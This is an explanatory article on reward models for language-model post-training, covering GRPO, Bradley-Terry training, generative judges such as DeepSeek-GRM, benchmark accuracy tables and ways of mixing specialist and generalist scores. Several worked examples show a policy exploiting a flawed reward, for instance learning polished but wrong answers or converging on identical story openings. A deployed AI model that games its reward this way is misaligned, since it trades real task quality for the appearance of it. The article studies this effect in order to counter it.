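# Combining Task-Specific Reward Models with Generalist Generative Reward Models

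## The two kinds of reward model and how they are trained

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Developers use reward models in post-training, the stage after a language model's initial training on large amounts of text, to make its answers more accurate, helpful or safe. The language model being scored is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system improves by trial and reward.

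A specialist reward model is trained to judge one kind of task, such as mathematics, code or the safety of a reply. A generative reward model (GRM) is a language model that writes a judgement and then gives a score or a verdict. A generalist GRM does this for requests of any kind. Specialists and generalists tend to have different strengths. Researchers have tried several ways of combining them, but there is no settled method yet that keeps the strengths of both.

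### How a reward changes a policy

Lambert's chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, from an online textbook on post-training, describes the basic loop. The policy writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights in small steps. An answer's advantage measures how far its reward is above or below that of other answers. The optimiser makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

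Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second large model to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that second model. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the group of answers supplies its own baseline:

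advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the prompt "A train covers 180 kilometres in two and a half hours. What is its average speed?" The right answer is 72 km/h. Two reward sources score the four answers. One is a verifier, which checks correctness against a known answer, a rule or a test. The other is a reward model that gives higher scores to well-presented explanations.

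| Answer | Verifier's reward | Advantage | Reward model's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 72 km/h, terse | 1 | +1.73 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B: 75 km/h, polished, with a slip in the arithmetic | 0 | −0.58 | 2.0 | +1.63 |
| C: 450 km/h | 0 | −0.58 | 0.5 | −0.82 |
| D: 90 km/h | 0 | −0.58 | 0.5 | −0.82 |

The verifier's rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so training strongly reinforces the one correct answer. Under the reward model, the policy learns to write like answer B, including its mistake. It learns nothing from the correct answer because that answer's score happens to equal the group's mean.

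Two properties of the formula matter when combining rewards. First, adding five to all four scores, or doubling them, leaves every advantage unchanged, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Second, if all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

In the basic form of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. It measures this drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and a weight of 0.04 on the KL penalty.

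### Scalar reward models and the Bradley-Terry loss

Most requests have no answer key for a verifier to check against. The usual substitute is a collection of human preferences, in which an annotator reads two answers to a prompt and marks the better one. A scalar reward model learns from these comparisons to score individual answers. It is usually a language model with one extra layer on top, which converts the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number.

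The standard way to train it rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, set it out, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores r:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice people actually made:

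loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose an annotator prefers the correct answer A to the polished answer B, but the reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at 2.0. The model gives the annotator's choice a probability of σ(−1), about 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. If training swaps the two scores, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the data do not fix their absolute level. A score of 2.0 from one scalar model therefore cannot be compared directly with a 2.0 from another. This does no harm within a single GRPO group as long as the same model scores every answer.

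### Written judgements, pairs and verifiers

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies reward models by output form and scoring pattern. The output can be a number (scalar), a number with a written critique (semi-scalar), or text alone, from which a program extracts the score or verdict (generative). The scoring pattern is either pointwise, where the model scores each answer separately, or pairwise, where it picks the better of two. All six combinations of output form and scoring pattern exist.

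| Output | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Bradley-Terry reward model | PairRM: the sign of one number picks the winner |
| Semi-scalar | CLoud: writes a critique, then a separate layer gives a score | A judge whose probability for the verdict token serves as the score |
| Generative | DeepSeek-GRM: writes a critique with a score for each answer | LLM-as-a-judge: a language model names the better answer |

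The meaning of "pointwise" varies a little. Liu and colleagues use it for models that may read several answers together before scoring each one, whereas *Think Before You Score* (2026), a study of reward models for image generation, reserves it for judging every candidate on its own. The paper also gives practical reasons to use pointwise scoring in RL. Scoring a group of G candidates takes G pointwise judgements, while comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for a group of four and 2,016 for a group of 64. Pairwise verdicts can also flip when the order of the two candidates is swapped.

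Verifiers are a somewhat separate case. In a typical setup, described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if the policy's final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. In the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, Wu (2025) counts such rules as reward models in a broad sense, but notes that these "model-free" rewards are typically task-specific. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) similarly place language-model judges at the general end of the scale and checks against ground truth at the specific end.

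GRPO needs one number per answer, and a pairwise judge does not supply one. A common workaround is to have the judge compare each answer with a reference answer, then use the probability of the token that picks the policy's answer as the reward. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, tested how well this works by training a scalar and a generative reward model from the same small base model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the same preference data. The generative model was clearly better at picking the preferred answer of a pair, but most of that lead disappeared when each model served as the reward in RL. They attribute this partly to the judge giving its verdict a probability near 1 once it has written out its reasoning, so the probabilities bunch together and carry little information about how much better one answer is.

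Wang and colleagues compare the sampled answers in pairs and reward each by its number of wins, instead of using probabilities as rewards. They want rewards to preserve the order of the answers (order preservation) and the gaps between rewards to reflect the gaps in quality (margin awareness). Counting wins preserves the order when the comparisons agree with one another. They argue that it also reflects the gaps in quality, though only roughly. Four consistently ranked answers always get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, however much better the best is than the next. On AlpacaEval2, an automated test of chat quality, the policy trained with win counts scored 41.3%, against 35.8% with probabilities.

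### Training a judge by reinforcement learning

Any capable language model can be prompted to act as a judge. Mahan and colleagues measured how much training improves its judgments. Their starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, agreed with the preference labels of a general chat dataset 67.75% of the time when it reasoned before answering. Trained reward models of several types, including Bradley-Terry, reached 73 to 74%.

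A generative judge could match them, but whether it did depended on the training data. The researchers had the judge write its own reasoning. When they trained it only on the examples that ended in the right verdict, its agreement stayed at 67.4%. When they trained it on contrasts between reasoning that led to right and wrong verdicts, agreement rose to 73.9%.

Reinforcement learning also uses both successes and failures, and it has become a common way to train generative judges. The judge takes the place of the policy. It receives a prompt and two answers, writes an analysis and ends with a verdict, which the training program compares with the labelled preference. In its simplest form, given in *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. GRPO then turns the rewards of several judgements on the same pair into advantages.

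This rule does not score the analysis. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that every token of the judgement gets the same credit, including those where the judge chooses and weighs its criteria. With only two possible verdicts, a judge that guesses is right half the time, and GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. The effect of lucky guesses should average out over many examples, but GRPO will keep reinforcing a bad habit that often leads to the right verdict, such as preferring the longer answer.

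Some later work therefore scores the reasoning too. *Judging the Justification* (2026) gives each sampled judgement a score of (O + λQ) / (1 + λ), where O is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, Q is the quality of the rationale, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. This weighting ranks every judgement with a correct verdict above every judgement with a wrong one, and ranks those with correct verdicts by the quality of their rationales. The method then trains the judge on pairs of high- and low-scoring judgements.

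Pointwise judges can also learn from pairwise labels. In *IRPM* (2026), the judge takes one answer at a time and generates a critique and a score. Because the text is sampled, the score varies between attempts. The method collects several scores for the preferred answer and several for the rejected one, then rewards each score according to how it compares with the other answer's scores.

### Self-Principled Critique Tuning

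DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu and colleagues built at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, shows the whole procedure for a generalist judge. Their method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning (SPCT), addresses the problem that general requests have no fixed criteria. A mathematics question calls for a correct result and a condolence letter calls for tact, so no single list of rules suits both. The judge therefore first writes principles for the request at hand. For the train question, these might be that the final figure must be right and the working easy to follow. The judge then writes a critique of each answer based on those principles and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

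A preliminary experiment suggested that the principles matter. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, the language model Gemma-2-27B picked the better answer 59.1% of the time without principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. It reached 68.0% with principles written by GPT-4o, which the researchers kept only if they led to correct scores. GPT-4o itself gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles and 1.7 points from the filtered ones. Because the filter relied on the right answers, the results with filtered principles show how much good principles could help rather than what a judge can achieve unaided. SPCT tries to teach the judge to write such principles itself.

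The first training phase, rejective fine-tuning, teaches the reward model to write judgements in the right format, with principles, a critique and scores. An existing DeepSeek model judges each labelled example three times. The researchers discard every judgement whose scores contradict the label, and they drop an example if all three judgements are correct, since it is too easy to be useful for training. For examples with several answers, a judgement is correct only if it scores the labelled best answer strictly higher than all the others.

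When an example is so hard that the model rarely gets it right, the researchers can reveal the best answer as a hint in the prompt and sample once more. But the hint sometimes led the model to take shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. The phase used 186,000 judgements selected in this way and 1.07 million examples of general instruction-following.

In the second phase, rule-based RL, the judge trains on 237,000 examples, writing its own principles and critiques for each. A program extracts the scores and compares them with the label. The reward is +1 if the labelled best answer scored strictly highest or, when there is only one answer to judge, if its score equals the true score. Otherwise the reward is −1. The judge writes four judgements per example. If three are right and one is wrong, the rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. GRPO subtracts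 the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so each correct judgement gets an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. A reward of 0 for failure would produce the same advantages after this normalization.

Liu and colleagues gave no extra reward for correct formatting and relied on a strong KL penalty to keep the judge close to its starting point. The largest penalty weight they tried, 0.08, was the most stable and is twice the value used in *DeepSeekMath*. When the penalty was too small, the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of test item and show biases in other domains. Even without the selected judgements from the first phase, the RL phase raised the judge's overall benchmark score from 66.1 to 68.7.

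### Scope and output are separate choices

The reward rule in SPCT does not depend on subject matter. DeepSeek-GRM is a generalist because its training examples cover mathematics, chat, safety and other requests. The same rule would produce a specialist if all the examples came from one field. "Specialist" and "generalist" therefore describe a reward model's training data and scope, while "scalar" and "generative" describe the form of its output.

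Every pairing of the two occurs in practice. Su and colleagues used GRPO to train separate generative judges for mathematics, code and safety, each of which writes a critique. The judge in *PrivacyAlign* (2026) covers a narrower task. It reads two answers from an AI agent, writes a short line of reasoning, marks whether each answer leaks private information and gives a preference between −2 and +2. *PrivacyAlign* trained this judge with RL to match human annotations, then used it to provide the reward for training the agent's model.

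Liu and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model from the same base model as DeepSeek-GRM and on largely the same broad preference data, which makes it a scalar generalist. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) uses legal questions to compare general-purpose language models acting as judges, fine-tuned judges that write their verdicts, and scalar reward models.

The literature does not always separate a reward model's training from the form of its output. *RightDiff* (2026), for example, sorts reward models into LLM-as-a-judge, scalar and generative. The first group differs from the third in training, because it consists of off-the-shelf language models that write judgements without having been trained for the task. Similarly, if a scalar mathematics model beats a generative generalist on mathematics, the result alone does not show whether the cause is its narrower data or its different output. Liu and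 colleagues' scalar and generative models come closer to isolating the effect of output, because they were trained on nearly the same data. The scalar model judged tasks with checkable answers better, but the generative model had the higher overall score.

### Where a combination can happen

A developer who has a mathematics specialist and a generalist GRM can combine their scores. Both models judge the same answer, and a formula turns the two results into one reward. The formula could be a weighted sum, or it could use gating, which counts the generalist's score only if the specialist finds the answer correct. Either way, it has to account for the two scores not being on a common scale.

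A second option is routing, which sends each answer or pair to whichever reward model suits it better. The models' scales still matter, because GRPO cancels differences in scale between prompts but not between two answers to the same prompt scored by different models.

The developer can also combine the models by training a single reward model that has the skills of both. Su and colleagues do this, and their model needs neither a formula nor a router. The difficulty is in training, where learning to judge one domain can damage the model's ability to judge another.

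Whichever option the developer picks, it has to reward the right behaviour in domains that need different kinds of judgement. Su and colleagues describe these differences for their three domains. Judging mathematics means checking the logic step by step, and judging code means working out whether a program does its job, including in unusual cases. Safety depends on reading the user's intent and refusing neither too much nor too little. A good average across domains can hide a serious weakness in one of them, and the policy will learn from the faulty rewards there as readily as from sound ones elsewhere.

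Many requests also belong to more than one field. A parent who asks how much paracetamol to give a child of a certain weight needs correct arithmetic and a safe reply. One sampled answer may have the right dose but no warning about the daily maximum, another may have a careful warning but the wrong dose, and a third may refuse to help. The reward has to rank them all, and neither a mathematics score nor a safety score alone determines the correct ranking.

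## Measuring where each model can be trusted

Before combining two reward models, a developer needs to know which one judges answers better for each kind of request. The usual tool is a table of each model's accuracy in each domain. To build it, the developer collects pairs of answers for which the better one is known, sorts the pairs by domain, and has every candidate model judge all of them. A pointwise model gets a pair right if it gives the better answer the higher score. A pairwise model should judge each pair in both orders.

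All the candidates have to judge the same pairs, because otherwise a difference in accuracy may only mean that one test set was easier. Shared pairs also show whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose a mathematics specialist and a generalist GRM each get 80 of 100 pairs right. If both fail on the same 20 pairs, choosing between their verdicts cannot raise accuracy above 80%, but if they have no failures in common, a perfect choice would get all 100 right. With only 100 pairs, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points, so a gap of that size between two models may be due to chance.

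### What the public benchmarks test

RewardBench (2024), the first widely used reward-model benchmark, covers chat, adversarial chat, safety and reasoning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor, on which leading models scored about 20 points lower. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished requests from real users. Five of its six domains are factuality, mathematics, safety, focus (whether an answer stays on topic) and precise instruction following, with constraints such as "Answer without the letter u". In these, the model must find the one good answer among four, so guessing is right 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are only two answers. The sixth domain, ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model ranks every correct colour above every wrong answer without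 strongly preferring one correct colour to another.

Four other benchmarks appear often in comparisons:

- RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how to train generative judges, it tests whether a model notices subtle errors and values substance over a polished style.
- JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with a plausible but wrong one from the same language model, as *FastGuide* (2026), a paper on steering text generation with rewards, describes. It covers general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.
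- PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) and has 18,593 prompts. PPE Preference uses choices made by members of the public, while PPE Correctness uses tasks with checkable answers.
- RMB tests judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, both on pairs and on longer lists from which the model must pick the best answer.

PPE Correctness measures how well a model recognises right answers, while PPE Preference uses a different kind of label to measure how well the model agrees with human preferences.

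Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, published a comparison in September 2026 that covers all five benchmarks. These are some of its accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Output | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 81.2 |
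| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Scalar | 76.7 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 64.2 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Generative | 64.7 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Generative | 64.4 | 72.4 | 63.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 |

A generalist scalar model with only 8 billion parameters, trained on many kinds of preferences, leads every column of the table, so a good scalar model is worth including as a baseline. But the generative models in the comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, so we don't know how it would fare against the reasoning models of 2026.

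Scores for the same model can also differ between papers. GPT-4o gets 67.1% on PPE Correctness here but 57.6% in the DeepSeek-GRM paper, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 69.2% here and 58.8% there. These gaps are larger than most of the differences between models, and could come from different prompts or model versions. If a developer fills in an accuracy table from published figures, the differences in it may reflect how the models were tested rather than how accurate they are.

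### DeepSeek-GRM against a scalar model

Liu and colleagues avoid that problem in the DeepSeek-GRM paper of April 2025 by running the same tests on DeepSeek-GRM and on the scalar model that shares its 27-billion-parameter base and most of its preference data. The scalar model scored higher on PPE Correctness (66.7% to 59.8%) and PPE Preference (68.3% to 64.7%). The GRM scored higher on RMB (69.0% to 57.9%) and, in the published totals, on RewardBench (86.0% to 81.7%).

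The breakdown by task gives a more useful picture than the totals:

| Task | Scalar model | DeepSeek-GRM |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness: broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 68.8 | 64.8 |
| PPE Correctness: mathematics (MATH) | 73.2 | 68.8 |
| PPE Correctness: advanced science (GPQA) | 56.8 | 55.6 |
| PPE Correctness: code (MBPP-Plus) | 68.8 | 50.1 |
| PPE Correctness: exact instructions (IFEval) | 66.0 | 59.8 |
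| RMB: helpfulness, pairs | 83.0 | 80.5 |
| RMB: helpfulness, lists | 64.0 | 62.3 |
| RMB: harmlessness, pairs | 51.0 | 76.1 |
| RMB: harmlessness, lists | 33.6 | 57.0 |

More than half of the GRM's deficit on PPE Correctness comes from code, where it did no better than guessing. Its lead on RMB comes entirely from harmlessness, where the scalar model was close to guessing on pairwise comparisons. The scalar model was slightly better on helpfulness. A developer with both models would want to use the GRM for safety and the scalar model for code, but couldn't tell this from the models' average scores.

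The paper reports RewardBench totals of 81.7% for the scalar model and 87.1% for PairRM, another baseline. But the scalar model's scores on the benchmark's four parts average 87.1%, and PairRM's average 81.7%, so the paper seems to have swapped either the totals or the part scores. If the part scores are labelled correctly, the scalar model beat the GRM on RewardBench and matched it overall, at 70.0% to 69.9%. Either way, the GRM did better on safety, scoring 88.0% against the scalar model's 75.7% or 52.3%, and worse on reasoning, scoring 83.8% against 89.8% or 92.0%.

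Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of reasoning questions and answers, while a GRM has to check the answer explicitly, which requires stronger reasoning ability. They did not test this explanation directly.

The first of two partial remedies is to show the judge a reference answer, which raised DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on PPE Correctness from 59.8% to 91.6%. This helps only where a reference exists, and in those cases a verifier may already be enough. Even with references, the judge reached only 75.9% on exact instructions.

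The second remedy is longer reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 95.6% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, compared with 83.8% for DeepSeek-GRM. But it scored only 73.3% on safety, and its average of 84.9% was slightly below DeepSeek-GRM's. DeepSeek-R1 had no special training as a judge. It also generated far more text, and because of the extra computation, the researchers tested it on only 300 examples.

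Results from later reasoning models confirm that the weakness in mathematics was not inherent to written judgements. In the mid-2025 results of Malik and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, scored 89.8% on mathematics, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the scalar model with the highest overall score, scored 77.6%. The scalar model did better on factuality (84.6% to 75.5%), safety (96.7% to 88.1%) and focus (98.4% to 80.5%).

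By mid-2025, the best reasoning judges had overtaken leading scalar models on mathematics. The scalar model still led on precise instruction following, another checkable task, by 66.3% to 61.9%. Claude Opus 4, though a strong language model, did not lead on mathematics, where it scored 74.9%. The two kinds of model ranked in the opposite order from the DeepSeek experiment on both mathematics and safety. The form of a model's output is therefore a poor guide to where it can be trusted, and the table has to be filled in for the particular models being used.

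### When a specialist earns its place

A specialist should have its clearest advantage where judging well requires knowledge that general training data lack. *E-GenRM* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a specialist for shopping assistants on Taobao, the Chinese e-commerce platform. The model lists weighted criteria for the customer's request, scores two answers on each criterion and adds up the results.

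The training labels come from a month of customer behaviour. The researchers worked backwards from each purchase and treated the answer that fitted the customer's later choices as the better one. They usually made the worse answer by changing one thing, such as leaving out a known preference or contradicting a fact about the product. An optional extension lets the model look up product information and reviews before it judges.

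The test of the reward models used 373 decisions labelled by e-commerce experts. A model got credit for a decision only if it picked the right answer with the options shown in both orders.

| Reward model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| E-GenRM-27B with retrieval | 87.40 |
| E-GenRM-27B | 82.57 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, with one rubric for the whole dataset | 80.43 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar generalist | 76.94 |
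| Scalar model with E-GenRM-27B's base and preference data | 66.22 |
| RM-R1, a generative generalist, best version | 47.99 |

The headline lead of 6.97 points is for E-GenRM with retrieval over baselines without it. With equal information, its lead over Gemini shrinks to 2.14 points, or eight of 373 decisions, which is about one standard error. Those eight came from familiar and difficult cases. On the 56 decisions involving behaviour or product categories absent from E-GenRM's training, Gemini got 47 right and E-GenRM got 45. Compared with a strong general judge, specialised training helped less than access to the right facts.

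The 16-point gap between E-GenRM and the matched scalar model is larger, but it does not measure the effect of written reasoning alone. E-GenRM was also trained on worked evaluations written by GPT-5.6-Sol, and GPT-5.6-Sol checked E-GenRM's factual claims during RL. In tests on a smaller version, adding the worked evaluations to plain preference labels raised accuracy from 63.3% to 68.6% in the first training stage alone.

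The scoring rule explains why RM-R1's score looks worse than guessing. A pairwise judge must pick the better answer in both orders, so one that guesses separately in each order is right 25% of the time. A scalar model gives an answer the same score in either order, so it would be right 50% of the time by guessing.

Sun and colleagues also used E-GenRM to train a shopping agent. GRPO training raised the agent's overall score on an in-house evaluation from 0.653 to 0.728 with E-GenRM as the reward, and to 0.715 with a Gemini judge calibrated by experts. In a 14-day test with Taobao customers, the agent trained with E-GenRM raised the rate of effective assistance by 1.39 percentage points and satisfaction by 2.33 points over a control. Sun and colleagues do not say how the control was trained, so the online result supports using E-GenRM but does not show that a general judge would have done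 worse.

Specialist reward models can also perform worse than general models. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 3,725 human-labelled pairs from nine tasks involving text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each pair comes with a criterion in ordinary language that the model must judge by. When ties were allowed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.54% and the open model Gemma-3 27B scored 65.12%, while existing reward models built for multimodal tasks scored lower.

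The criteria probably put those specialists at a disadvantage, because a model trained on fixed preferences has learned one notion of quality and may be unable to apply another on request. Jin and colleagues trained reward models on a mixture that included 69,000 pairs with written preferences, and reached 65.36%, about level with the general models. On some tasks, including generating audio or 3D objects from text, existing models of both kinds did poorly, so combining them would offer little and the developer would do better to collect new training data.

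Specialised training can also lower accuracy outside its target. In their study of specialists and mixed training, Su and colleagues report that on RMB, the 7B RM-R1 model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is more accurate than its base model on code (82.0% vs. 77.0%) but slightly less accurate on safety (75.7% vs. 78.4%). The accuracy table therefore needs updating whenever a model in the combination changes.

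### From benchmark accuracy to a better policy

An accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a good policy in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the policy on rewards learned from people's preferences. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results after RLHF. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, calls this discrepancy the "proxy gap".

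Malik and colleagues measured how well RewardBench 2 predicts a reward model's performance in two uses. The first was best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Across 113 reward models choosing among 16 answers, benchmark scores correlated with task performance at 0.87.

The second was training with PPO, where the link was much weaker. The researchers trained the same policy with 17 reward models. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good ones. Performance fell sharply, even with some of the highest-scoring reward models, when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or when the reward model had learned from a different distribution of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a successful reward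 model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model.

The link is weaker partly because a benchmark's answers are fixed, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones, and partly because an accuracy score counts all mistakes equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a policy's probabilities change during training. In its simplest case, the push on an answer equals the answer's current probability times its advantage, which here is the reward minus the policy's average reward. A common answer can therefore gain probability faster than a better but rarer one.

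The table assumes a policy that usually answers wrongly, sometimes gives a mediocre answer and rarely gives an excellent one. It compares how strongly training pushes each answer up or down under the true reward and under a reward model that mistakenly gives the mediocre answer zero reward.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Push | Mistaken reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0 | −0.135 | 0 | −0.030 |
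| Mediocre | 0.35 | 0.5 | +0.096 | 0 | −0.018 |
| Excellent | 0.05 | 1 | +0.039 | 1 | +0.048 |

Under the true reward, training favours the mediocre answer most, and the policy may keep producing it for a long time. The mistaken reward moves the policy towards the excellent answer from the start, although a benchmark would penalize the reward model for failing to rank the mediocre answer above the wrong one. The same mistake would do harm if the policy never sampled an excellent answer, because every reward would then be zero.

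Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design accuracy measures that weight each mistake by its likely harm. These measures usually predicted the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy did, though their correlation with those results was sometimes still weak.

Generative judges show a similar gap. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained two kinds of judge for creative writing, one that reasons before its verdict and one that gives only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The paper then used the judges to train policies. Each policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge picked one, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like the one picked. In seven of eight matched settings, the judge without reasoning produced the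 policy with the higher peak rating.

More training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful. One reasoning judge produced a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

The experiment does not show that reasoning itself caused the worse results, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The ratings came from a third model that, like the judges without reasoning, gives only a verdict, and it may have shared their preferences. When Raychev and colleagues had another language model compare 80 pairs of stories from the resulting policies, it preferred the stories from policies trained without reasoning in 42 pairs, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained without reasoning began with the same line, so a high rating did not mean the writing was varied.

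In other experiments, the more accurate reward model did produce the better policy. Wang and colleagues trained one starting model with three different reward models, whose benchmark averages were 62.3, 64.3 and 66.2. The resulting policies ranked in the same order on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, scoring 71.5, 73.6 and 74.8. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the view that accuracy is useful for screening candidate reward models.

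The most relevant test pairs for a combination are therefore pairs of answers sampled from the developer's own policy on the training prompts. The developer can use these pairs to rule out weak candidates in each domain, then do short training runs with the rest to see which rewards improve the policy.

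## Mixing the scores of both models in one training run

The most direct way to use a specialist reward model and a generalist GRM together is to have both score every answer and combine the two scores into one reward. Simply adding the scores often fails because they are on different scales.

### Why the scores do not simply add up

The Bradley-Terry loss does not fix the level of a scalar model's scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that this level can even differ from one prompt x to the next, by any amount C(x):

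shifted score(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

A score of 3 can be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. A GRM such as DeepSeek-GRM gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10, so ties are common and the smallest nonzero difference between scores is 1. A verifier gives 0 or 1.

GRPO removes the prompt term when it subtracts the group's mean, but this doesn't correct for differences in spread between the two models' scores. Suppose a specialist's scores for a group range from −5 to 5, while the GRM's marks are all 6 or 7. The specialist will mostly determine the order of the sums, even if the developer meant both models to count equally. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, but only after the scores are summed, when the specialist already dominates. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting written music into computer programs, describes the same problem for any set of rewards with unequal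 variance.

Weights can correct for spread, but the right weight is hard to find. For example, one answer to the train question might be correct and terse, and another wrong and polished. The correct answer gets 1 from the verifier and 4 from the GRM, and the wrong one gets 0 and 9. With a weight of 0.1 on the GRM, the correct answer wins by 1.4 to 0.9. With a weight of 0.3, it loses by 2.2 to 2.7. The two tie at 0.2. If these are the only answers in the group, GRPO gives the winner +1 and the loser −1 however small the margin, so moving the weight from just below 0.2 to just above it reverses the update.

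With marks from 1 to 10, two answers can differ by at most nine marks, so any weight below 1/9 keeps every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. No weight can guarantee this for a scalar reward model, whose scores have no upper or lower limit.

Even when the weight ranks the answers correctly, training can reinforce a wrong answer. The next table adds two more wrong answers to the group and shows the advantages under two weighted sums and a gate, which counts the GRM's score only if the verifier accepts the answer.

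| Answer | Verifier | GRM mark | Sum, weight 0.1 | Sum, weight 0.3 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, terse | 1 | 4 | +1.43 | +0.72 | +1.73 |
| B: wrong, polished | 0 | 9 | +0.44 | +1.25 | −0.58 |
| C: wrong | 0 | 2 | −0.94 | −0.98 | −0.58 |
| D: wrong | 0 | 2 | −0.94 | −0.98 | −0.58 |

With a weight of 0.1, answer A ranks first, but B still has a positive advantage because its score is above the group's average. The policy therefore learns to write more answers like A and more like B.

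*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested plain weighted sums of the scores from a mathematics verifier and a scalar mathematics reward model, with a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 on the verifier. The trained policies scored between 55.9% and 58.7% on tests with easily checked answers, and between 60.2% and 61.4% on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard for a program to check. Training with the verifier alone gave 58.3% and 61.0%, so adding the reward model this way raised either score by at most 0.4 percentage points.

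### Turning scores into probabilities

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues looked for a transformation that would give the sum a clear meaning. They call an answer good on some property, such as helpfulness, if people would prefer it to a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's score. The prompt term cancels in the subtraction. The transformed reward is the logarithm of that probability:

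u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. If the judgements on two properties are independent for any given answer, the sum of the transformed rewards is the log-probability that the answer is good on both.

In one of the paper's examples, the first answer has a 0.9 probability of beating the reference on each of two properties, while the second has a probability of 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. The raw scores, measured relative to the reference, add up to about 4.39 for both answers, so summing them treats the answers as equally good. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second, so training favours the more balanced first answer by a factor of 1.8.

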